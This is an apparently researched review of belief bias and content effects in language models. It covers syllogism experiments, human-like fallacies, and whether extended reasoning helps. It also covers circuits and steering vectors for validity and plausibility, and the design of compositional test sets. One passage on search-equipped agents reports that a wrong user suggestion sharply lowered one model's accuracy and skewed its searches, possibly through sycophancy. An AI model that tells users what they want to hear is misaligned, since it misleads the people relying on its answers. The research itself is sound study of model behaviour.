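Language models learn from text in which most statements are believable, so one might expect them to judge arguments partly by whether the conclusions are believable, as people do. Early models clearly did. The best recent models make almost no errors on simple syllogisms, but in other recent models belief bias is hard to distinguish from a general tendency to favour one answer, "valid" or "invalid".

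### Early comparisons with people

Lampinen and colleagues gave people and models the same comparisons, syllogisms and Wason selection tasks. They released their first results in 2022 and published an expanded version with human participants in 2024. They wrote new problems so that models could not have memorised the answers. Each comparison and syllogism had one version that agreed with common knowledge ("ants are smaller than whales"), one that contradicted it and one that used nonsense words. The rules in the Wason tasks were realistic, arbitrary or nonsensical.

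The study tested five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 trained to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5. In the main human experiment, 625 people each answered one question from each task. Another 360 took part in a follow-up that paid a bonus for solving the selection task.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | High accuracy, no significant content effect | The same |
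| Syllogisms | Moderate accuracy, higher when logic and belief agreed | The same, for all five models |
| Selection task | Close to chance overall, better with realistic rules | Generally more accurate than people, and better with realistic rules (clearly in three models, marginally in two) |

On the syllogisms, the main effect in both people and models was a tendency to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Most of the models, like people, were more sensitive to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 did not show this interaction, and their answers generally depended more on content than on logic.

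These results depend partly on how researchers extract a model's answer. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probability of each possible answer with its probability in a neutral context, to correct for a model's general tendency to produce certain words. Without this correction, several models labelled every syllogism valid, but the others still showed content effects. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved accuracy slightly but did not remove these effects.

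Lampinen and colleagues also compared how long people took to answer with the models' confidence, measured as the gap between the log-probabilities of a model's first and second choices. Models tended to be more confident on the comparisons and syllogisms that people answered faster, even after allowing for the type of content and whether the answer was right. The link was weaker for syllogisms than for comparisons, and there was none for the selection task. This suggests that people and models find some of the same items difficult. It is weaker evidence that they reason in the same way, because an awkwardly worded item could slow people down and make a model less certain for unrelated reasons.

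Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at PaLM 2 in *A systematic comparison of syllogistic reasoning in humans and language models*. Larger versions were more logical than both smaller ones and people. But even the largest was sensitive to the logically irrelevant order of the terms and confidently drew wrong conclusions from certain syllogisms. All of these models are now several generations old, so the findings are mainly of historical interest.

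### Fourteen newer models

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models, most of them from 2025, on 160 syllogisms. These were 40 syllogisms with real content and three variants of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. Each model judged every syllogism under four kinds of prompt and three randomness settings.

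Six of the 14 models scored above 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6%. Twelve models did better on congruent items than on incongruent ones, and the other two did better on incongruent items. The average gap was 10.81 percentage points in favour of congruent items. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, at 46.9 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B had gaps of under 1 point.

These gaps are not a clean measure of belief bias. Poddar and colleagues count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so three quarters of the items fall into that category. Their published totals imply the following numbers of items:

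| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Most congruent items are therefore invalid, and most incongruent items are valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 64 of the 82 congruent items right (78%) but only 20 of the 78 incongruent ones (26%), a 52-point gap that would not reflect any beliefs.

We can allow for this by estimating the gap each model would show if content had no effect. The last column below gives this estimate, assuming that each model accepts valid and invalid arguments at the rates implied by its published scores, regardless of what the arguments are about.

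| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Congruent | Incongruent | Gap (points) | Gap expected if content made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 43% | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 12.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 | 4 |
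| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.9 | under 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the largest gap in the study, but nearly all of it comes from the model answering "invalid" to almost everything. Another of the paper's measures supports this reading, since the model gave the same answer to the real and nonsense versions of a syllogism 92% of the time.

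Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, has a gap of 28 points, which is about what we would expect from a model that rejects more than half of all valid arguments regardless of content. The gap is therefore not good evidence that belief bias survives extended reasoning. The model changed its answer on about 18% of the syllogisms when nonsense words replaced the real ones. Content may have affected it in some other way, or its answers may just have been inconsistent.

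Belief bias seems more likely in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 3 27B. Gemini's gap is about 10 points larger than expected. Gemma's gap is negative because the model accepts too many arguments, but the gap would be about 11 points lower if content made no difference.

Across all 14 models, the expected gap averages about 7 points, which leaves about 4 of the 10.81 points for belief. The effect on ordinary content could be larger, because half of the items use nonsense words, where belief can't have much effect. Measuring it properly would require comparing acceptance rates for believable and unbelievable conclusions using only items with real content.

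Poddar and colleagues also found that more accurate models had smaller gaps. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that gets nearly everything right cannot do much worse on one type of item than on another. People show stronger content effects on harder problems, so models that have mastered simple syllogisms could also show stronger effects on harder ones.

Content effects also extend beyond syllogisms about facts. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested inferences about what is obligatory or permitted, and matching inferences about what is certain or possible. An incongruent item might start from the premise that nobody has to care for their children. The models showed human-like content effects with both kinds of inference.

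### Human-like fallacies without familiar content

Models can also make human-like mistakes about subjects on which they have no prior beliefs. For example, this argument is tempting but invalid: she is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic; she is quiet; therefore, she is clever. She might be tall, athletic and quiet without being clever. In a similar problem about playing cards, 60% of people accepted the unwarranted conclusion.

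According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people make such mistakes because they treat the first premise as a question with several possible answers. When a new fact matches one of the answers, they tend to discard the others too early. The theory is precise enough for a program to calculate which fallacy to expect on a given problem.

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used such a program to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in invented situations, such as an alchemist studying imaginary substances, to avoid content effects. They then asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from the premises.

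The study measured each model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Among more capable models, a larger share of the wrong answers were fallacies that the theory predicts. The rank correlation was 0.360, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Accuracy did not rise with capability (−0.04). It averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%.

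The correlation concerns only the make-up of a model's errors. It does not show that better models commit more fallacies, and Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between capability and the share of all answers that were fallacies. The low accuracy is specific to these problems, because the program kept only those it predicted people would get wrong. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the reasoning models among them were limited to 2,400 tokens (words or word fragments) for thinking.

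The order of the premises also mattered, as it does for people. When Richardson and colleagues reversed it, 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies became correct answers, as did 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 20% of Gemma 3 27B's. The effect was statistically significant for most of the models. It fits the theory, since a reasoner who first hears that she is quiet has no alternatives to discard yet.

The earlier paper *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) found that newer OpenAI models committed human-like fallacies more often. GPT-3 did so 18% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so 33% and 34% of the time. It suggested that models learn these errors from text written by people. According to the erotetic theory, the same habits produce both good and bad reasoning, so a model could learn the fallacies even from examples of people reasoning well.

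The two trends show that content effects are only one way a model's errors can resemble human errors. Neither trend establishes whether belief bias grows with capability.

### Does longer reasoning help?

If belief bias comes from answering too quickly, a model that works through the premises before answering should show less of it. Poddar and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step made no significant difference to accuracy. Giving them four solved examples lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%, even though one example warned against confusing a plausible conclusion with a valid one.

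Prompting a model to reason is a weak test of whether reasoning helps, however, because reasoning models get extra training in how to use written reasoning well. Several of the most accurate models in the study are reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning by default, also scored 96%. These models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute their scores to reasoning alone.

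Better-controlled studies from 2026 examine two related biases, confirmation bias and anchoring. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or accept evidence for one's existing beliefs and to resist evidence against them. Anchoring is the tendency for an initial number or piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. Belief bias differs from both because it affects judgements of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, with no new evidence involved.

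Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, studied confirmation bias in conversations about invented things. A model might be told that members of a made-up category normally have a certain property, and conclude that a particular member has it. It then receives further facts, some supporting the conclusion and others defeating it. The bias gap is the model's accuracy after supporting facts minus its accuracy after defeating ones.

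The table gives this gap in percentage points for default reasoning problems, where general rules hold unless there is an exception, and inheritance reasoning problems, where properties pass from a category to its subcategories unless something blocks them.

| Model | Default reasoning | Inheritance reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, without extended reasoning | 94 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 67 | 30 |
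| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning model) | 67 | 0 |

The comparison within Qwen3-32B is the most informative because the model's weights are the same with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on almost eliminated the bias. Reasoning does not always remove it, however, since GPT-5-mini's gap with default reasoning was as large as Qwen3-32B's with reasoning off. GPT-5-mini correctly classified a defeating fact as weakening the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20.3% of the time.

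Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether bias shrinks as a model thinks for longer. The study ran seven models from four families on 30 short scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had two versions, one with an irrelevant feature, such as an arbitrary number, and one without. The bias score measures how far the feature shifted the model's answer, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

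Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and no model's bias fell reliably as it used more tokens. Only anchoring was clearly in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163. Confirmation bias leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but this result was not reliable because the test had only five scenarios.

The tasks may explain the difference from the Qwen result. A model can check whether an exception defeats a rule, but it has no comparable way to check a management decision. The models also used much less reasoning than the settings allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting above zero. The study therefore provides little evidence about very long reasoning.

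A model's susceptibility to anchoring can also differ from its susceptibility to confirmation bias. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about fictional events and a small set of documents to search. To test anchoring, they changed which of two conflicting documents came first in the results. To test confirmation bias, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask the model to check it.

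The wrong suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5. However, Claude Opus 5 was 26 points more likely to give the wrong answer when the misleading document came first. Much of this drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy came from its searches, which were 41 points less likely to retrieve any document that contradicted the suggestion. Xiao and Yu note that this could be confirmation bias, trust in the user, or sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

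A model's resistance to one of these biases is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to another, and none of the three studies tested belief bias. The Qwen result makes it plausible that reasoning reduces belief bias on problems a model can work through step by step. A direct test would give one model syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions, hard enough that it makes some errors, and vary only the length of its reasoning.

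### Where models differ from people

Some errors that look like belief bias may have a cause peculiar to language models. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) argues that models keep traces of their original training to predict the next word. It predicts that they will do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

One test in "Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of one place turns "dog" into "eph". The decoding rule is the same for any text, but GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% of the time when it was improbable.

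This resembles belief bias in that the content of the answer interferes with a rule that should ignore content, but believability plays no part. A sentence about a penguin borrowing a stapler from an accountant is improbable as text, but it is not false in the way that "whales are smaller than ants" is. A person decoding the message letter by letter might also guess a sensible word, but an odd sentence seems unlikely to make most of their answers wrong.

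A 2024 follow-up tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did much better than earlier ones, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer tokens, when the answer was probable. Reasoning training had therefore reduced the effect but not removed it. The result is two years old, and current models may well do better.

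On the selection task, people in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments often chose the two cards named in the rule, an error psychologists call matching bias. The models made this error less often, but they more often chose a card the rule does not cover, such as F when the rule is about cards with D. The PaLM 2 models sometimes did as well with nonsense rules as with realistic ones, whereas people stayed near chance on nonsense rules.

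Psychologists commonly assume that people reason more easily about obligations and permissions than about what is known or possible, which is one explanation for their success with the drinking-age version of the selection task. The models tested by Ozeki and colleagues differed from people here too, as the type of reasoning they did better on depended on the task.

### Three explanations

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects in models. A third comes from the argument that people who reject a valid but unbelievable conclusion may be sensibly doubting a premise.

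Language models may learn biased reasoning from the people who wrote their training text. Much of that text contains arguments, including bad arguments for popular conclusions. This would explain why models commit human-like fallacies even about imaginary substances, since they could have learned the pattern of argument from the text. It doesn't easily explain why their errors on the selection task differ from human errors.

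Most statements in the training data are believable, so a model that expects believable statements will predict text better. That expectation could then affect how the model judges arguments, even if it had never read a bad argument. The cipher results support this explanation, because people rarely publish botched decodings for a model to copy. The explanation accounts less well for the fallacies about imaginary substances, where no conclusion is much more plausible than another.

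Doubt about premises can't fully explain belief bias in language models. A model may treat premises as uncertain, as people do in everyday life, but this would explain only why it rejects valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. In Lampinen and colleagues' data, the larger effect was that models tended to accept any argument with a believable conclusion, valid or not.

These explanations are compatible, and each might be right about part of the effect. Several experiments could help to separate them:

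- **Use conclusions that are true but rarely stated, and others that are false but often repeated**, such as popular myths. If the problem is plausible text, models should favour the familiar myths. If they are responding to what they represent as true, they should favour the rare truths. Researchers would first have to check that the model knows which statements are true.
- **Put a nonsense word in the premises**, as Stephens and colleagues did with "krabbers" in their experiments on people. A model then has little reason to doubt either premise by itself. If it still rejects valid arguments just as often when the conclusion is unbelievable, doubt about particular premises is probably not the main cause.
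- **Train small models on artificial text** in which the researchers separately control how often statements are true and how good the arguments are. Copying predicts a bias only if the training text contains biased arguments. The plausible-text explanation predicts one even if every argument is valid, as long as some statements are much more common than others.

The last experiment would be the most decisive, because it changes the proposed causes directly. Lampinen and colleagues recommend work of this kind, and Dasgupta and colleagues' biased-exposure experiment is a partial precedent. It created a content effect by controlling which phrases appeared in which type of inference. Every label in the network's training data was correct, so some content effects can arise without copying human errors, although copying may still contribute to those in large language models.

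## How logical form and plausibility are represented inside the network

A model that rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is false may have no rule for validity, or it may have one that something else in the network overrides. Researchers can't tell which from its answers alone, just as they can't with people. To stop making the error, a model without a rule has to learn one, but if it already has one, weakening whatever overrides it might be enough. When a network's weights are public, researchers can look for the cause by reading and changing any of the numbers inside it.

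In each layer of a Transformer, attention heads copy information between word positions and add it to the vector, or list of numbers, at each position. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to predict a property, such as validity, from these vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, in which they copy part of the activity from one run into another and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activity to push the output in a particular direction.

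### A circuit for completing syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a circuit, a small set of components that together perform a particular task. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights, prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured how much higher it scored C than B. Letters suit this test because nobody has beliefs about them.

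To find the parts that connect the two premises, they replaced the second B with an unused letter, then restored the original activity one part at a time to see what brought back the preference for C. Along with similar experiments on the other letters, this suggested four steps:

1. Early heads favour B, because the prompt ends with "all A are" and the first premise continues the same words with B.
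2. At the second B, other heads pick up information about the first one.
3. A head in a middle layer carries this information to the position of C and lowers the score for B. It has this effect on whichever of the 26 letters it attends to.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the prompt, and the preference shifts from B to C.

Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and point out that human experts instead apply rules of inference. They tested the circuit by replacing the output of chosen heads with its average, which removes any information specific to the prompt. Performance fell when they did this to the heads in the circuit, and recovered fully when they did it to all the others. The circuit also still worked when the wording changed, for example from "All ... are" to "Each ... is".

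Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. Some prompts had true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and others had false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). The model needed the circuit for both kinds, but the circuit was enough by itself only when the premises were true. The researchers suggest that heads outside the circuit add world knowledge that interferes with the logic. This doesn't quite follow, because if the other heads only interfered, removing their contribution should have helped with false premises, but the model did worse without them.

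A second experiment gives better evidence of interference. The choice between "mortal" and "humans" shouldn't depend on whether the argument is about men or something else. When the arguments used letters, changing the subject had almost no effect on average on the gap between the two scores. When they used words, it reduced the gap by an average of 0.66, about three times the baseline gap, though the effect varied a lot between items (standard deviation 1.27).

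### Validity and plausibility as directions

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten larger models, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models judged whether syllogisms were valid and, in a separate task, whether statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true. At each layer, the researchers took the vector just before the answer and calculated:

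v(validity) = average when the model answers "valid" − average when it answers "invalid"

They calculated v(plausibility) in the same way from the answers "true" and "false". Both formulas use the model's own answers, right or wrong, because they wanted to find out what the model treats as valid or true.

In late layers, adding or subtracting the validity vector reversed nearly all validity judgements, and the plausibility vector did the same for judgements of truth. Neither had much effect in early layers. The two vectors also pointed in similar directions. In the two models the paper examines most closely, their similarity was between about 0.5 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The validity vector's similarity to the vectors for two other distinctions, harmless versus harmful and broader versus narrower category, was only about 0.1 or −0.1.

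These controls make it unlikely that any two such judgements would look alike. However, "valid" and "true" are closer in meaning than "valid" and "harmless", and the similarity appears in late layers, where the network computes its output. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the related meanings of the answer words. A control in which the model classified words as spelled "correctly" or "incorrectly" would help to rule this out.

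Models with more similar vectors also tended to show more belief bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this bias as the average difference believability makes to the acceptance rate, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (believability fully determines the answer). Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in bias, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10).

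The similarity between the vectors can't explain why step-by-step reasoning helps. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-32B's bias from 0.35 to 0.10 and helped the other models too, but the similarity did not change significantly. The written steps may have already determined the answer by the time the model reaches the position the researchers measured.

To test for a causal connection, Bertolazzi and colleagues used the plausibility vector to steer judgements of validity, and the validity vector to steer judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this reversed more than three quarters of the answers. This result follows partly from the similarity between the vectors. If two vectors have a similarity of 0.6, adding one also moves the activity along the other, by 60% of the added vector's length. The experiment shows that what the vectors share can change the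 answer, but it doesn't establish that a model normally judges an argument by first working out whether the conclusion is true.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from training data, because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, but they did not test this.

### Reducing the bias by steering

If the network's representations of validity and plausibility overlap, separating them should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activity when judging truth from its average activity when judging validity, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model therefore made about as many errors as before, but they were spread more evenly over believable and unbelievable conclusions. This looks more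 like a change in how readily the model answers "valid" than an improvement in its logic.

In Qwen3-14B, the bias fell from 0.21 to 0.04 and the reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure may be a copying error, because it matches to two decimal places the accuracy the paper gives for the same model with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also chose the layer based on how well steering worked there, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new data.

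*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds its vector from the difference between a model's average activity on questions it got right and on those it got wrong. The researchers computed the vector from 2,400 syllogisms and tested it on another 2,400. The table shows results for prompts without solved examples. In the first four rows, the researchers added the vector with the same strength and sign for every argument.

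| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, conditional steering | 77.8% | 92.6% | 17.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, conditional steering | 85.3% | 85.3% | 7.1 | 5.2 |

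The content effect in this study measures more than belief bias. It averages two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments. A model that called every argument valid would therefore score 50 points even if it ignored plausibility. Llama 3.2 1B started close to this, so much of its improvement may come from no longer favouring one answer. Valentino and colleagues found that adding the vector generally raised accuracy on invalid arguments and subtracting it raised accuracy on valid ones, as we would expect if the vector mainly controls how readily the model answers "valid".

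Small remaining effects may be due to chance. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, a paper written for a competition on reducing content effects, calculated how large an effect an unbiased model would show on average:

expected effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

Here a is the model's accuracy and N is the number of items in each of the four combinations of validity and plausibility. For 90% accuracy and 600 items per combination, the formula gives about 1.4 points. Qwen 2.5 7B's remaining effect of 1.0 is smaller than that, so it is not evidence of bias.

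Steering every argument in the same way did not help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B, so Valentino and colleagues also tried conditional steering. For each new argument, this method finds the training arguments that produced the most similar activity in the model, then steers the model towards the label, valid or invalid, that most of them have.

Llama's jump to 92.6% is some of the best evidence that a model can contain information about validity that its answers don't fully reflect. But the system learned from correctly labelled arguments, and the training and test arguments appear to come from the same set of syllogistic forms. The activity might therefore only reveal an argument's form, and the system might have learned from the labels which forms are valid. Testing the system on forms missing from its training data would distinguish these possibilities.

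Steering also made the three models tested worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity by 2% to 4% for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B and by 9% to 12% for Gemma 2 9B. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, Llama and Qwen improved by 3 to 4 points, but Gemma fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. None of them improved on Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model can detect when formal logic conflicts with factual common sense.

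### Symbol-like mechanisms for abstract patterns

Syllogisms mix a rule with content that can interfere with it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the content by using random words and word fragments. Llama 3 70B saw two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete a third. After "cup tree cup" and "lamp road lamp", for instance, "fish door" should continue with "fish". The model was right 95% of the time, and Yang and colleagues identified three types of attention head that contribute:

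- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the earlier ones and mark it as an A or a B according to which one it matches.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that currently fills that role.

The evidence comes from patching between "cup tree cup" (ABA) and "tree cup cup" (ABB), where the last word is the same but is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. If patching activity at that word changes the model's answer to fit the other pattern, the activity must carry information about the word's role. Patching between prompts with the same pattern but different words identified a separate group of heads, in later layers.

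The last stage resembles how a computer program looks up a variable's value. Fodor and Pylyshyn could call this an implementation of a symbol system, but the model learned these heads during training rather than having them built in.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. The networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, but completed the pattern without the other two types of head. To measure how much a network relied on abstract roles, Li and Webb altered its activity at the third word of the example, subtracting the average activity for an A and adding the average for a B, or the reverse. They then calculated the flip rate, which is the share of answers that switched to the other pattern.

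Varied training data made the biggest difference. The flip rate was close to 0% after training on 200 examples and 100% after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two patterns, it was 5%, even though the network got new examples right. Adding eight more patterns raised it to 95%. These rates were measured when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued well beyond that point, so a network can change how it solves a task while its score barely changes.

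One of their experiments resembles context-tying. They trained networks on data in which some words appeared only as A and others only as B. When this was true of every word, the networks still did almost perfectly on ordinary test items, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero. When the words swapped roles at test time, these networks failed if their vocabulary was small but succeeded if it was larger.

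The architecture mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at about 90% or above when Li and Webb removed features of the Transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, and even simple networks without attention showed the same signs of abstract roles. These results count against the idea that a network needs built-in symbol-like mechanisms, at least for a task this simple.

### Do representations combine as expressions do?

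If a network represents phrases compositionally, it should be possible to work out its representation of "jump twice" from its representations of "jump" and "twice". An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, turned this idea into a measure. A homomorphism is a mapping f that preserves a way of combining things, so that

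f(x ∗ y) = f(x) · f(y)

Here f maps a phrase to its vector in the network. An and Du trained a small extra function to predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. They call this function's average error the homomorphism error. A low error is supposed to mean that the vectors combine in a regular way.

One study tested small Transformers on a language modelled on SCAN, using commands with more actions than those in training. Inserting up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands lowered accuracy from about 47% to 42% and raised the error for phrases such as "jump twice" from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to this error explained 73% of the variation in average accuracy. Training the networks to keep the error low also produced a small but statistically significant improvement in accuracy (p = 0.023).

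It is unclear what An and Du's prediction error measures, because they define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". A function that receives both vectors can predict the phrase's vector perfectly by averaging them, whether or not the network understands the phrase. The error's link with accuracy may be real, but training the network to reduce the error could help for an unrelated reason, such as keeping the vectors small.

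*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares internal representations with performance in 12 models with 2 to 14 billion weights. One test, AddOne, checks whether an inference still holds after an adjective is added. A runner who set a new record has set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. Another test, PLANE, includes cases such as a small elephant, which is an animal but not a small animal. Probes found information about the right answers in every model, but the models' own scores varied widely. Llama 2 7B's score on AddOne fell from 78 to 18 after it was trained to follow instructions.

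Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode compositional knowledge but often fail to use it. They acknowledge, however, that probing can't establish whether a model uses the information. A probe might also succeed by learning a surface heuristic, such as that "alleged" usually blocks the inference.

Some models may have given the same answer to every question, which could also explain the gap. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, the score a constant answer would get if the two possible answers were equally common. Three scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which also looks like the result of a constant answer. If so, the high AddOne scores are not evidence of compositional ability, and the drop after instruction training need not mean that the models lost that ability.

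### From a rule-like circuit to following a rule

The syllogism circuit has better causal support than the adjective–noun probes, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 applies a rule of inference. In every syllogism, the repeated term drops out and the conclusion links the other two. A model could therefore complete all 15 valid forms that Kim and colleagues tested by naming the term that appears once in the premises and hasn't appeared in the conclusion. This shortcut would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, although that conclusion doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested no invalid forms, so their results don't show whether the circuit is sensitive to validity.

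The model did not use even this shortcut reliably. On the form in which the researchers found the circuit, it ranked the right term above the repeated one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the 15 forms, its accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. The circuit was necessary and sufficient on the four forms where accuracy was at least 60%, none of which contained negation. Pythia-1B had a similar pattern of activity but got only 30% of the letter problems right, so a network can have the circuit and still usually give the wrong answer.

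A network might also follow a rule through a mechanism that researchers weren't looking for. Two Qwen models suppressed the repeated term at a different position from GPT-2 and got all the letter problems right. Similarly, a low flip rate in Li and Webb's experiments is evidence against one kind of abstract representation, but does not rule out every other kind.

We also don't know how far these findings extend to larger models. Kim and colleagues traced the syllogism circuit only in models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and found that more heads seemed to contribute in complicated ways as GPT-2 grew. Yang and colleagues studied a much larger model, but on a task with two patterns and no meaningful content, so we can't tell from their results whether the symbol-like heads would keep working when a conclusion is unbelievable. Reasoning models may also apply a rule partly through the text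 they write, with each step depending on earlier ones. A circuit that explains a single prediction would then explain only part of how the model reached its answer.

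## Building test sets whose combinations are really new

Outside researchers can trace circuits only in networks whose weights are public, so for other models they must rely mostly on test scores. A high score on a held-out split is evidence that the network learned a rule only if it had no easier way to find the answers. Withholding combinations from training doesn't guarantee this, because a withheld combination may have exactly the same effect as one that stayed in training, or it may have appeared in the pretraining data.

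### Different steps, same result

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied the first problem with small Transformers that apply a sequence of functions to strings of letters. Three of the functions are as follows:

- Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order.
- Mode returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie.
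- Filter keeps only the vowels.

Suppose the training data contain "sort, filter, mode" and the test contains "sort, mode, filter". Given "planet", the first sequence produces "aelnpt", then "ae", then "a". The second produces "aelnpt", then "a", then "a". A network that learned to map "planet" to "a" in training can give the right answer to the test sequence without having learned what any of the functions does. The shortcut fails on "bridge", where the first sequence returns "e" and the second returns nothing, because mode picks "b" and filter removes it.

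Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Two sequences F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs if F(x) = F′(x) for every input x in the set. The two sequences above are equivalent over strings whose mode is a vowel. For a whole test set, the degree of sharing is

δ = (test sequences with an equivalent in training) / (all test sequences)

To see what happens without equivalences, the researchers used six random one-to-one mappings, each replacing every letter with another. They compared the resulting sequences of mappings on 1,000 strings and found no two that did the same thing. For each sequence length from two to six mappings, they then trained networks on 80% of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Direct models, which learn to give only the final answer, scored 0% at every length. Step-by-step models, which also learn to write the result of each mapping, were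 nearly perfect.

The direct models had learned their training data, scoring between 90% and 100% when a familiar sequence came with a new string. With sequences of two functions, there are only 24 training sequences, and each amounts to a single table that links 26 letters to 26 others. A network can learn the 24 tables separately without learning the six mappings behind them.

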